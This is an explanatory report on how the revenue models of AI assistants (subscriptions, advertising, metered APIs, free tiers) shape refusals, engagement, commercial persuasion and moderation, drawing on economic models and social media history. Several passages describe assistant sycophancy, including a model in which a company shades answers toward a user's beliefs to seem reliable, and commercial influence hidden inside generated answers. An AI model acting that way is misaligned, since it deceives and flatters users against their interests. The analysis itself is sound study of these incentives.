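# How the ways AI assistants earn money affect their safety behaviour

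## Who pays for AI assistants, and which safety decisions are at stake

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks in conversation with a person. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. The best-known assistants are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta's Meta AI and xAI's Grok. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

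AI assistants are expensive to run, and the companies recover their costs in several ways. A revenue model is how a company earns money from its assistant. It may matter for safety because it changes what the company gains or loses when the assistant declines a request, keeps a user talking or recommends a product. Safety behaviour means everything an assistant and its maker do to prevent harm, such as refusing dangerous requests, answering candidly and acting against abusive use.

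### Four revenue models

Under a flat subscription, the user or their employer pays a fixed sum each month, however many messages the user sends. The company therefore bears the inference cost (the cost of the computing that produces each answer) and usually sets usage limits to keep it down. One example is ChatGPT Go, a low-cost plan that OpenAI brought to the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026).

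Advertising adds a third party, the advertiser, who typically pays per thousand ad views or per click, while the user pays nothing or a reduced price. Here too the company bears the inference cost and has to recover it from the advertiser's money.

An API (application programming interface) is a connection that lets other companies' software use a model. The buyer pays by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. Because the bill rises with use, the buyer bears the inference cost plus the seller's margin. Many buyers are downstream firms, which build their own products on the model, such as a tutoring app. These firms also need a revenue model, and if they charge their users a flat fee, they take on the risk that those users will use the product heavily.

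The money for an AI assistant's free tier can come from ads, other people's subscriptions, investors, or free users who later upgrade. The link between ads and free use is unusually visible in ChatGPT, where free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

Let *n* be the number of messages a person sends in a month and *c* the average inference cost per message.

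- A subscription at price *S* leaves the company *S* − *cn*.
- Ads that earn *a* per message leave (*a* − *c*)*n*.
- An API that charges *p* per message leaves (*p* − *c*)*n*.
- A free tier without ads leaves −*cn*, plus whatever the user may pay later.

So one more message from a subscriber costs the company *c*, while one more message through the API earns it *p* − *c*. An ad-funded service gains from another message only if *a* is larger than *c*. This picture is deliberately crude. It omits, most importantly, that subscribers who use the assistant often may be less likely to cancel, in which case the subscription fees they keep paying can cover the cost of their heavy use.

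Most of the large companies run several of these business models at once. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, described its business in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) as a system of subscriptions, a free tier with ads and commerce, and usage-based APIs. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of such platforms, treats the amount of advertising, the usage limits and the subscription price as linked choices. Ad money can pay for a more generous free service, but that gives people less reason to subscribe.

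### How assistants differ from search pages and social feeds

Much of the evidence about revenue and safety comes from search engines and social networks, which have relied on advertising for decades. It applies only partly to AI assistants.

One is cost, because an assistant has to compute every answer afresh, whereas showing one more page of links or one more post costs a platform very little. Friar puts the cost of useful output at cents per million tokens. That is next to nothing for a short reply, but it adds up over a billion weekly users, and long tasks use far more tokens. Friar also reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. She argues that more computing would have brought in more customers sooner. The figures are consistent with that, but they would look much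 the same if revenue were paying for the computing, which she says it also does. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that the price of inference has fallen sharply for models of comparable performance, and each fall makes a free or ad-funded message easier to afford.

The other reason is that the company's own model, which the company can retrain, writes the assistant's answers. A search page mostly links to pages that other people wrote, and a feed mostly shows other people's posts. Qiu and Mei (2026) argue in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that this difference changes what advertising can be. Advertisers buy a slot on a search page, but commercial influence could enter a generated answer through its choice of sources, the options it compares or the emphasis it gives them, with no visible ad. Qiu and Mei found that the major services they examined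 kept ads visibly separate from answers as of May 2026, so their argument is more about what the technology permits than what companies have done.

Readers of a generated answer also have less to check it against. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* that such answers let people bypass the websites a search page would have sent them to. People bring private matters to assistants too. Friar mentions users who try to make sense of health symptoms or prepare for a doctor's visit.

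### Four safety decisions

A company that runs an AI assistant has to decide when the assistant should refuse a request because the answer may cause harm. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, as when a nurse asks about the dangerous dose of a common drug and gets no answer. This annoys customers, who may leave. When the assistant grants a request it should have refused, the harm often falls on a stranger, such as the victim of a fraud it helped to write. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction and so isn't reflected in the price.

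Companies also decide how far to pursue engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product. They measure it in messages, time or return visits. They can't tell from the number of messages alone whether engagement is high because the assistant is useful, because some features make it hard to stop, or because the assistant is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

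The decision whether to persuade is harder to define, since any recommendation persuades to some degree. Qiu and Mei offer a definition for the commercial case. Take the probability that the system recommends a product, or that the user selects it, when someone has intervened in the system on behalf of a commercial interest. Subtract the probability for the same user in the same situation without the intervention. The difference is the commercial influence. In their notation, with *x* for the product, *u* for the user's preferences, *c* for the situation (no longer the cost of a message) and π for the intervention, it is

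*P*(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − *P*(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*).

The influence can work by naming a product, framing a whole category favourably, directing the user to some action, or slowly changing what the user wants. Qiu and Mei accept that some of it helps people, who may be glad to learn of a suitable product. They also count it as influence when a platform favours its own products with no advertiser involved, so a company without ads can face this decision too. Its assistant could promote the more expensive plan, for example.

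Last, a company decides how much to spend on moderation, which means detecting and acting on harmful content or use. Automated classifiers (programs that sort messages into acceptable and suspect) do part of this work, and human reviewers do the rest. Few customers pay for either directly. Social networks mainly moderate what users post, while an assistant's maker has to monitor both what users ask for and what its own model writes.

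### What an incentive is, and what it does not prove

A company has an incentive to do something when it gains more by doing it than by not doing it. Suppose someone has been chatting with an assistant until two in the morning, and the most helpful reply would be to suggest going to bed. If ads pay for the service and each message earns more than it costs, that reply loses the company money. If the person pays a flat subscription, the same reply saves the company the cost of further messages, unless the late conversations are the reason the person subscribes. The company's incentive to give this advice therefore depends on how it is paid, even though the advice is equally good in both cases.

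The incentive alone does not show that the ad-funded company trains its assistant to keep people awake. The company may care about its users, worry about its reputation, or not have noticed the effect. Competition can also weaken this incentive. In a mathematical model by Zhang and colleagues, competition pushes a company toward answers without ads because users who dislike the ads can switch to a rival. This result is theoretical and depends on switching being easy. Showing what a company actually does requires other evidence, such as internal documents, a change in the assistant's behaviour after a change in revenue, or an experiment that compares versions of the product. OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Its commercial interest is a good reason to test that statement, but not to presume it false.

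### The market in late 2026

The six companies have made quite different choices. OpenAI shows ads to logged-in adults on its two cheapest plans. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, and used the promise as a selling point in a Super Bowl commercial aimed at OpenAI, as MacRumors (2026) reported.

| Company and assistant | Where ads appear | Where they do not | What businesses can buy |
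|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Free and Go plans | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans | Workplace plans, metered API, ad space |
| Anthropic: Claude | Nowhere | All plans | Workplace plans, metered API |
| Google: Gemini | AI Overviews and AI Mode, both in Google Search | Gemini app, as of 7 December 2026 | Workplace plans, metered API, ad space in Search |
| Microsoft: Copilot | Below Copilot's answers | Qiu and Mei list no exempt plan | Workplace Copilot, metered cloud access to models, ad space |
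| Meta: Meta AI | Meta's social apps, with chats as one source for targeting | Meta AI's replies, so far as Meta has disclosed | Ad space across its apps |
| xAI: Grok | No documented ads in Grok | Grok, so far as is publicly known | Metered API |

Two of these entries may not last. In May 2026 Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of paid ads in either the Gemini app or Grok. In December 2025 Google's head of global ads denied any current plan for ads in Gemini, but by April 2026 Google's chief business officer was open to the idea. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism then found a Google job listing for an engineering director to build ads into the app that would use clues from several messages to work out what a user might buy. Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that Google changed "Ads" to "Monetization" in the job title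 after the Bureau got in touch, but left the description unchanged. The listing is good evidence of a plan, though it gives no launch date. In October, Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google had extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions.

Musk said in August 2025 that when a user asks Grok to solve a problem, "advertising the specific solution would be ideal at that point" (Fortune, 2025). No launch of such ads was publicly known by early December 2026. Grok does advise advertisers inside the ad-buying tool of X, Musk's social network (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds Grok-powered insights to Ads Manager*), but that is different from showing ads to people who talk to Grok.

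Advertising has grown fastest on ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads a "last resort" in 2024, according to The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026). OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026. By March they had reached an annualized run rate (what a full year would bring in at the recent pace) of $100 million, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*, and on 31 August OpenAI announced a run rate of $1 billion. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, and ads in 83 countries. That month OpenAI was also adding visual ads to ChatGPT's image generator, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (2026).

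In early December Friar said that the ad business had reached a run rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holidays. She added that the $3 billion was extrapolated from a single peak day and was not a steady rate, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026). The research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's total revenue at about $50 billion a year, so ads make up roughly 6% of the total at the peak rate and about 4% at the pre-holiday rate.

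Ad revenue for the whole of 2026 must be smaller than the run rates suggest. Even on the generous assumption that ads earned money at an annual rate of $1 billion from launch until the end of August, $2 billion through November, and $3 billion throughout December, the total comes to about $1.3 billion. In April, OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads for the year, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. OpenAI has projected total 2026 revenue of roughly $35 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), and $1.3 billion is under 4% of that.

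Business customers currently bring in far more of OpenAI's revenue, more than half according to Sacra. But a small source of revenue can still strongly influence decisions if managers expect it to grow. OpenAI has reportedly told its staff to put short-term revenue ahead of adding users as it prepares to sell shares to the public (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

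## Economic models of moderation under advertising and subscription

One formula can hold all four revenue models. A company's monthly profit from an average user is

*F* + (*a* + *m* − *c* − *k*)*x* − λ*H*.

*F* is the flat fee, *x* the number of messages, *a* the ad revenue per message, *m* the metered price per message, *c* the inference cost and *k* the cost of moderating a message. *H* is the harm, in dollars, that the user's conversations cause in the month to the user or to a stranger. The company bears a share λ of that harm through lawsuits, fines or lost business, ranging from λ = 0, where it can ignore the harm, to λ = 1, where there is no externality.

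Leaving harm aside, one more message changes profit by *a* + *m* − *c* − *k*. As before, the change is negative under a flat subscription or a free tier without ads, and positive under ads or metered sales if revenue from the message exceeds its costs, which now include moderation.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The average user sends 300 messages a month. The company adopts a stricter refusal policy, after which the average user sends 10 fewer messages a month and 0.2% of users leave. Inference costs half a cent per message, and moderation costs nothing extra. The subscription service charges $20 a month, the ad-funded service earns 1 cent per message, and the metered service charges 2 cents per message.

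| Revenue model | Monthly profit per user before | Change if 0.2% leave | Change if 1% leave | Change if 0.2% leave and the company saves 5 cents of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $18.50 | +1.3 cents | −13.6 cents | +6.3 cents |
| Ads | $1.50 | −5.3 cents | −6.5 cents | −0.3 cents |
| Metered | $4.50 | −15.9 cents | −19.4 cents | −10.9 cents |
| Free, no ads | −$1.50 | +5.3 cents | +6.5 cents | +10.3 cents |

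Each month, the flat-fee company saves 5 cents in computing on each subscriber who stays and loses $18.50 for each one who leaves, so it breaks even when about 0.27% of subscribers leave. If the policy drives away a further 0.2% every month, the gain disappears by the second month. Departures matter much less to the ad-funded company because each user is worth only $1.50 to it, and most of its loss comes from users sending fewer messages. A subscription company therefore has more reason to worry about annoying users, while an ad-funded or metered company has more reason to worry about shortening their conversations.

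The last column adds harm, assuming that the policy prevents 50 cents of harm per user and that the company bears 10% of harm, so it saves 5 cents. This saving almost cancels the ad-funded company's loss. The policy costs the metered seller 15.9 cents, far less than the harm it prevents, but the seller would have to bear about 32% of the harm to break even. Similarly, a company that bears 10% of the harm gains from spending another dollar on moderation only if that dollar prevents more than $10 of harm, unless the moderation also pleases users or advertisers.

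This arithmetic leaves out the chance that free users will pay later, so it implies that the company would gain most by closing the free tier. Zhang and colleagues include that chance in their model, where an ad-free answer earns nothing at once but makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. A subscriber in the model is worth the monthly fee minus the inference cost, divided by 1 − β, where β is the value today of a dollar earned next month. If the fee exceeds the inference cost by $18.50 a month and β = 0.99, a subscriber is worth $1,850. A refusal that lowers the chance of a subscription by three in a million then costs the company more than the half cent it saves on computing. The $1,850 figure is too high for real subscribers, because they cancel and subscribers in the main version of the model never do. Even so, it shows that the saving on computing may matter little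 compared with the chance of a future subscription.

The example has other gaps. It assigns no value to the 10 refused messages, some of which may have been harmless and useful. It also assumes that the users who leave are average, but those who run into refusals may well be heavy users or the people who cause the harm. A metered service is likely to lose many messages at once when a customer leaves, because one downstream firm may account for a great many of them. Such a firm also shares the work of preventing harm with the model's maker, and economists have modelled this division separately. Finally, each company in the example has a single plan, whereas most real companies offer a menu of plans, a choice that *Monetizing Intelligence* analyses.

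Perhaps the most serious gap in the model is that stricter moderation never attracts users or advertisers. If advertisers paid 1.8% more per message for a safer service, the ad-funded company's loss would disappear. Economists who study social media have focused on such gains, which come from users in one set of studies and from advertisers in another.

### Removing posts to gain readers

*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a social network that removes some people's posts to attract other people. Users are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are, and they all agree on which posts are more extreme. The model is meant for material such as threats, slurs and graphic violence, not partisan disputes.

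Each user gets satisfaction from posting and from reading. A user at position *t* on the scale gets α*t* from posting, on the assumption that people with more extreme views care more about voicing them. Reading is worth *v* to everybody, minus the annoyance of every post more extreme than the reader's own. If the platform removes all posts above a cutoff *y*, and everyone between *t* and *y* takes part, the user's satisfaction is

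α*t* + *v* − (*y*² − *t*²)/2.

People stay away if this is negative, and those whose posts the platform removes leave too. If the platform lowers the cutoff, it therefore loses extreme users and may gain moderate ones.

An ad-funded platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants the largest audience. With *v* = 0.25 and α = 0.2, values from one of Liu and colleagues' illustrations, and no moderation, everyone whose extremeness is below about 0.53 finds the site too unpleasant, and 47% of people use it. If the platform removes posts above 0.71, it loses the most extreme 29% but gains everyone below 0.53, and its audience rises to 71%. A lower cutoff would only lose more users, because everyone at the moderate end has already joined.

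A subscription platform chooses a fee as well as a cutoff. With the same numbers and no moderation, its best fee is 0.21 (in the same units as satisfaction), which only the most extreme 22% of people will pay. It earns nearly half as much again by removing everything above 0.41 and lowering the fee to 0.17, so that all the remaining 41% subscribe. In this sense, a subscription platform that moderates does so more aggressively than an ad-funded one, keeping a smaller audience that finds the site pleasant enough to pay for.

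The subscription platform is also less likely to moderate at all, because a fee drives moderate people away first and those who remain mind extreme posts less. If α rises to 0.5, so that extreme users care more about posting, the ad-funded platform still removes everything above 0.71, but the subscription platform does best by removing nothing and charging 0.35. Its customers are then the most extreme 29%, the same people the ad-funded platform removes, though the exact match is a coincidence of these numbers. At *v* = 0.25, the ad-funded platform moderates whenever α is below 0.71, and the subscription platform only when α is below about 0.32.

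In the model, subscription platforms have either the mildest content or the most extreme, and ad-funded platforms fall in between. The model therefore does not support a general claim that subscriptions make platforms safer. In an essay on the paper, Yildirim, Zhang and Liu cite Gab and MeWe as subscription-based networks that moderate little and appeal to free speech.

Liu and colleagues also compared the written policies and revenue models of 103 social media platforms, using paid graders to code the policies. Only two platforms did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Among the rest, ad-funded platforms tended to have less restrictive policies. Both findings fit the model, but the first is based on just two platforms, and written policies may differ a good deal from what moderators enforce. Liu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

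They also calculated the cutoff that would be best for users as a whole. At α = 0.2 it is 0.61, stricter than the ad-funded platform's and laxer than the subscription platform's. This benchmark adds up the satisfaction of everyone on the platform, including the pleasure that extreme users take in posting. It leaves out people who never use the site but are harmed by what its users plan there. In the notation of the profit formula, the part of *H* that falls on non-users is missing from both the company's decision and the standard used to judge it.

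### Why a platform might prefer a leaky filter

Real filters delete some posts they should leave and miss some they should remove, which the model has so far ignored. In July 2018, Facebook's hate speech detector took down a passage from the US Declaration of Independence because it contained the phrase "merciless Indian savages". Liu and colleagues represent such errors with an accuracy parameter δ between 0 and ½. The filter removes a post above the cutoff with probability ½ + δ and a post below it with probability ½ − δ. At δ = 0, it removes posts at random with probability ½. At δ = 0.4, it removes 90% of the posts it should remove and 10% of those it should leave.

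Neither advertising-funded nor subscription platforms moderate if their filter is too inaccurate. Once the filter is good enough, a platform may delete more acceptable posts than extreme ones, because the prospect of removal has already kept most extreme users away. The number of deleted posts is therefore a bad guide to how extreme a platform is. When an already accurate filter improves further, both kinds of platform relax their standards, because they can keep moderate users satisfied while removing less.

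A subscription platform always wants a better moderation filter, because it can then attract more people and charge them more. An ad-funded platform may prefer a flawed filter even if a perfect one is free, because extreme users who slip past the filter still see ads and, up to a point, add more to the audience than they drive away. Yildirim and colleagues describe the result as a "porous community with more eyeballs".

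This result holds only when people don't much mind having a post removed. If they mind a lot, wrongful deletions drive away too many moderate users, and the ad-funded platform also does best with a perfect filter. Parts of the argument also rest on extensive numerical calculation instead of a full proof. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt the common explanation that platforms moderate badly only because the technology is not ready. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, complained of high error rates, and in 2019 he put the company's spending on moderation at 5% of revenue, or $3.7 billion. Under the model, a company could spend heavily on moderation and still have little to gain from the last improvements in accuracy, though this does not establish whether Facebook wanted a better filter.

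### Advertisers who care about the content

In the main version of that model, advertisers pay the same for each user whatever appears beside their ads. In *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, Madio and Quinn (2024) drop this assumption. Their platform earns money only from ads, and some of its content is unsafe, meaning embarrassing to a brand but not plainly illegal. Advertisers always lose when their ads appear near it. Users may dislike it too, which Madio and Quinn call congruent preferences, or enjoy it, which they call conflicting preferences. The abstract's phrase "congruent preferences for unsafe content" therefore refers to a shared dislike. Users also find ads a nuisance.

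Stricter moderation affects advertisers by making the site safer for their brands and by changing the size of the audience. Let *b* be an advertiser's loss from unsafe content, *r* the value to the advertiser of reaching a user, and φ the user's enjoyment of unsafe content, which is negative if the user dislikes it. In the simplest version, moderation attracts advertisers only if *b* is greater than *r*φ. This condition always holds if users dislike the content. If they enjoy it enough and the brands have little to lose, the platform removes nothing.

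If moderation is cheap, a platform moderates more as advertisers become more sensitive to unsafe content. If moderation is expensive, the amount rises and then falls. With the parameter values behind one of Madio and Quinn's charts, the platform removes about 10% of unsafe content when advertisers' sensitivity, *b*, is 0.3, 13% when it is 0.45, and 10% again when it is 0.7. At high values of *b*, making the site safe enough would cost too much, so the platform lowers its ad prices instead. An advertiser boycott may therefore lead the platform to cut ad prices without removing more unsafe content.

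Madio and Quinn compare the platform's choice with the one that would maximise the combined gains of the platform, advertisers and users. At first, they exclude from those gains any pleasure users take in unsafe content. The platform moderates too much when brands stand to lose a lot and users either enjoy the content or care little either way. It moderates too little when users enjoy the content and brands' losses are modest.

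More surprisingly, the platform also moderates too little when users strongly dislike unsafe content, even though users and advertisers then both want it removed. A cleaner site attracts more advertisers, and their ads annoy the users whom the moderation was supposed to please, so the platform moderates less. If users don't mind ads, the platform has more reason to moderate, and it may remove all unsafe content if doing so costs little enough.

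In this model, a rule that forces the platform to moderate more leads it to charge advertisers more, yet the number of ads rises. Because ads are a nuisance, users who dislike unsafe content only slightly can end up worse off. A tax on ad revenue reduces moderation because it makes each advertiser less valuable to the platform. A tax per user usually increases moderation, except when users strongly dislike unsafe content.

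Stronger competition for users makes platforms moderate less, unless users' dislike of unsafe content is strong enough to outweigh the extra ads. Zhang and colleagues find that competition also pushes an assistant towards ad-free answers. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues model how many ads a company shows and leave out unsafe content, so a company could respond to a rival by both showing fewer ads and refusing fewer requests.

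### What changes in a private conversation

Both models were built for sites where people read one another's posts, but someone who talks to an assistant normally sees nobody else's conversations. In the model of Liu and colleagues, this removes the annoyance term, and the user's satisfaction becomes α*t* + *v*. Everyone then wants to use the service and any cutoff only loses users, so neither an ad-funded nor a subscription company would moderate anything.

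The claim that advertising leads to frequent but mild moderation, and subscription to rare but severe moderation, should not be applied to assistants, because it rests entirely on users being put off by one another's content. Makers of assistants also refuse requests and ban abusive users, but they must have other reasons for doing so. Content that users publish is a partial exception. If a user posts an abusive image generated by an assistant on a social network, other people see it, and some may blame the assistant's maker.

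The result about filters also changes. On a social network, an extreme post that slips through drives some readers away, so even an ad-funded platform has some reason to catch it. In a private conversation, a harmful answer that slips through may leave the user satisfied, and the company loses only λ*H*, plus any loss from advertisers who find out. But customers notice a wrongful refusal immediately. Companies under every revenue model therefore have a commercial reason to reduce over-refusal, but much less reason to catch the dangerous requests they miss. Unless λ is large, they may well use better classifiers to refuse less.

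Both social media models also leave out computing costs, and with them the losses that a heavy user on a flat plan can cause.

The concern for brand safety carries over better to AI assistants, though in a different form. Other people don't see the ads beside a private answer, so an advertiser suffers mainly when a screenshot, a lawsuit or a news report makes the conversation public. Madio and Quinn's main model suits this case because, as in a scandal, a brand's loss depends on how much unsafe content the platform carries, not on how many users it has. But unlike the platform in the model, an AI company can keep ads out of a risky conversation and let the conversation continue, which protects only the brand.

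An assistant's maker is in some ways closer to a newspaper than to a social network, since its own model writes the text. Madio and Quinn briefly consider ad-funded news outlets, which weigh readers' tastes against advertisers' when deciding how controversial their content should be. Their example is the Stop Funding Hate campaign of 2016, after which The Body Shop, Walkers and other companies said they would stop advertising in the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun*. But an editor can read the paper before it goes to print, while an assistant's maker sets general policies for a very large number of answers that no person will check.

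Harm can also come from the advertising itself. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024) model a platform that can earn money from ads, subscriptions or both, and whose ads may inform or manipulate users. Their model is closer to the worry about commercial influence inside a generated answer than any model of offensive posts. Ordinary moderation would not address this influence, because the company that moderates also sells the ads.

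### Liability and reputation

Without readers, much depends on λ, whose value is uncertain. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, which keeps λ low for social networks. Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that the protection is weaker for a company whose chatbot produces the harmful text, although no court had yet ruled on this.

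Later decisions have not settled the question. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes a preliminary ruling in which a court treated Google's AI Overviews as the company's own statements, because they rewrite sources into something new instead of pointing to them. The ruling is contested and concerned damage to a reputation, but its reasoning would apply to almost any answer from an assistant. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), at least one court has treated an entire chatbot as a product, which makes claims of defective design possible. By contrast, the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that a federal court in California set no fixed rule in two cases about Meta's use of generative AI to alter content, the later one from March 2026, and left open, as a question of fact, whether Meta had contributed enough to lose the protection.

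Companies can also win without testing the question. When ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to an embezzlement scheme, OpenAI defeated his claim under ordinary defamation law and chose not to invoke Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*

λ is hardest to determine when the victim never used the assistant. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts accept that defence, companies will bear little legal liability for such harm, whether a subscription or an advertiser paid for the conversation. If courts reject it, a rise in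 λ could easily outweigh the difference of a few cents between the revenue models in the worked example.

A company may lose customers and advertisers after a scandal, even if no court holds it liable for the harm. But this pressure works only on what people notice, and it can reward the wrong behaviour. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a user who does not know how reliable an assistant is in her field, and a company that wants it to look as reliable there as it advertises. In the model, telling the plain truth is never the company's best policy, however the user checks answers. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best to shade some answers towards what she already believes. It does best to exaggerate away from her beliefs if she checks all answers at the same rate.

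The result is theoretical, and it assumes that the company can adjust its answers for this purpose. But in the model, the company earns nothing directly from agreement, and no advertiser is involved. The incentive could arise however a company earns money, since every company that promotes its assistant as reliable wants customers to believe it.

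## What happened to moderation on social media when revenue was at risk

Advertisers, banks and paying users have all threatened social media companies with a loss of revenue over harmful content. The companies' responses are the closest thing to a historical test of the economic models, but the test is loose because advertisers often objected at the same time as politicians and journalists, making it hard to tell whose pressure mattered.

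### YouTube after the 2017 withdrawals

Advertising supplied most of YouTube's revenue in early 2017, when The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on videos by extremist groups. YouTube shares ad revenue with the people who make the videos, so some of the brands' money could reach the extremists. In March the British government and The Guardian suspended their ads, and AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson followed in the United States.

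YouTube responded mainly by demonetizing videos, which means leaving them online with few or no ads. In April 2017 it stopped running ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. More advertisers left in November over sexual comments on videos of children, and in January 2018 YouTube raised the threshold to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. Many harmless small channels lost their ad income. The rules protected brands, but extremist groups could still use videos without ads to recruit.

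YouTube also took some action against the content itself. In June 2017 it put inflammatory religious and supremacist videos behind a warning and stopped recommending them. In December it promised that Google would have more than 10,000 people working on harmful content the following year. Pressure from advertisers may be only part of the reason. Terrorists had attacked Manchester and London that spring, British ministers were threatening internet companies with new laws, and Germany passed a law in June with fines of up to €50 million for companies that failed to deal with illegal posts. The advertisers' influence is clearest in the thresholds for earning ad money, because those did nothing to meet the governments' demands.

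YouTube's ad revenue rose from about $8.2 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018, according to figures later published by its parent company, Alphabet. The new rules may have satisfied advertisers, or the audience may have been too large for them to give up.

### The Facebook boycott of July 2020

More than 1,000 companies paused their Facebook ads in July 2020 in a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit. The Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and other civil rights groups organised it because they were angry about hateful posts during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Unilever, Coca-Cola and Starbucks also stopped buying ads, though not all the large brands formally joined.

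The boycott had little visible effect on Facebook's revenue. Revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier, twice the growth rate of the previous quarter. Facebook had millions of advertisers, most of them small businesses, and said the 100 largest supplied only 16% of its revenue. The pandemic raised demand for ads by moving shopping online, so revenue might have grown even faster without the boycott. The Information reported that Zuckerberg told employees a threat to a small percentage of revenue would not make him change policy.

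Facebook did tighten some rules that year. In late June it banned ads that describe people of a particular race or immigration status as a threat, and in October it banned Holocaust denial. But a presidential election was approaching, and in July auditors Facebook had hired to review its civil rights record severely criticised the company, so it is unclear how much the boycott contributed.

In September, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed on common definitions of harmful content with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, had launched GARM in 2019 to help brands keep their ads away from harmful or illegal material. Common definitions like these later became a target for lawsuits and regulators.

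### Twitter under Elon Musk

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and later renamed it X. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports that he immediately cut half the workforce, including nearly a third of the trust and safety team, which works to protect users. He also reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts. In the following weeks, the average proportion of hate speech on the platform quadrupled.

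Many advertisers left X or spent less there after Elon Musk's takeover. X's parent company disclosed ad revenue of $2.3 billion in 2023, $1.7 billion in 2024 and $1.8 billion in 2025, according to Weprin's *SpaceX filing*. *Elon Musk's Hard Sell to Advertisers Failed to Move the Needle* (2026) reports that the 2025 figure was about 59% below that of 2021, the last full year before the takeover.

Advertisers had reasons to leave besides looser moderation. Musk dismissed many of the people who sold ads, and in 2023 he told advertisers who had stayed away to "go fuck yourself". Weak demand for online ads in late 2022 cannot explain such a lasting loss, since Meta's ad revenue grew by 16% in 2023.

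Losing revenue does not force a company to change its moderation if the person in charge is willing to accept the loss. Advertisers cut their spending on X heavily, yet Musk did not restore the old moderation system. Instead, he hired Linda Yaccarino, a former head of ad sales at NBCUniversal, to win them back. He had taken the company private, so he did not have to answer to public shareholders for the losses.

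Subscriptions did not replace the lost ad revenue. Weprin puts the combined number of active paying subscribers to X and Grok at 6.3 million. If each paid $8 a month, the US price of X's standard plan, they would bring in about $600 million a year. Annual ad revenue had fallen by more than $2.5 billion since 2021.

### The legal fight over advertiser boycotts

In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large brands, alleging that they had used the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to organise an illegal boycott. According to the complaint, at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on Twitter in November and December 2022, and dozens more cut their spending substantially (MediaPost, *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*). X had officially rejoined GARM a month before it sued (MediaPost, *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*). Within days of the lawsuit, the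 federation closed GARM because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

Some advertisers settled early. X dropped Unilever from the suit in October 2024, and Unilever said X had committed to meeting its "responsibility standards", according to The Star's *Musk's X reaches deal to drop Twitch from lawsuit over ad spending* (2025). This promise about safety concerned Unilever's brands and may have changed little for users.

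Federal judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026, as Reuters reported in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). She ruled that, on the facts X alleged, even a joint boycott would not have broken antitrust law, because the advertisers had not tried to hand the market to a rival of X or to stop anyone else from advertising there. She did not decide whether the advertisers had acted together.

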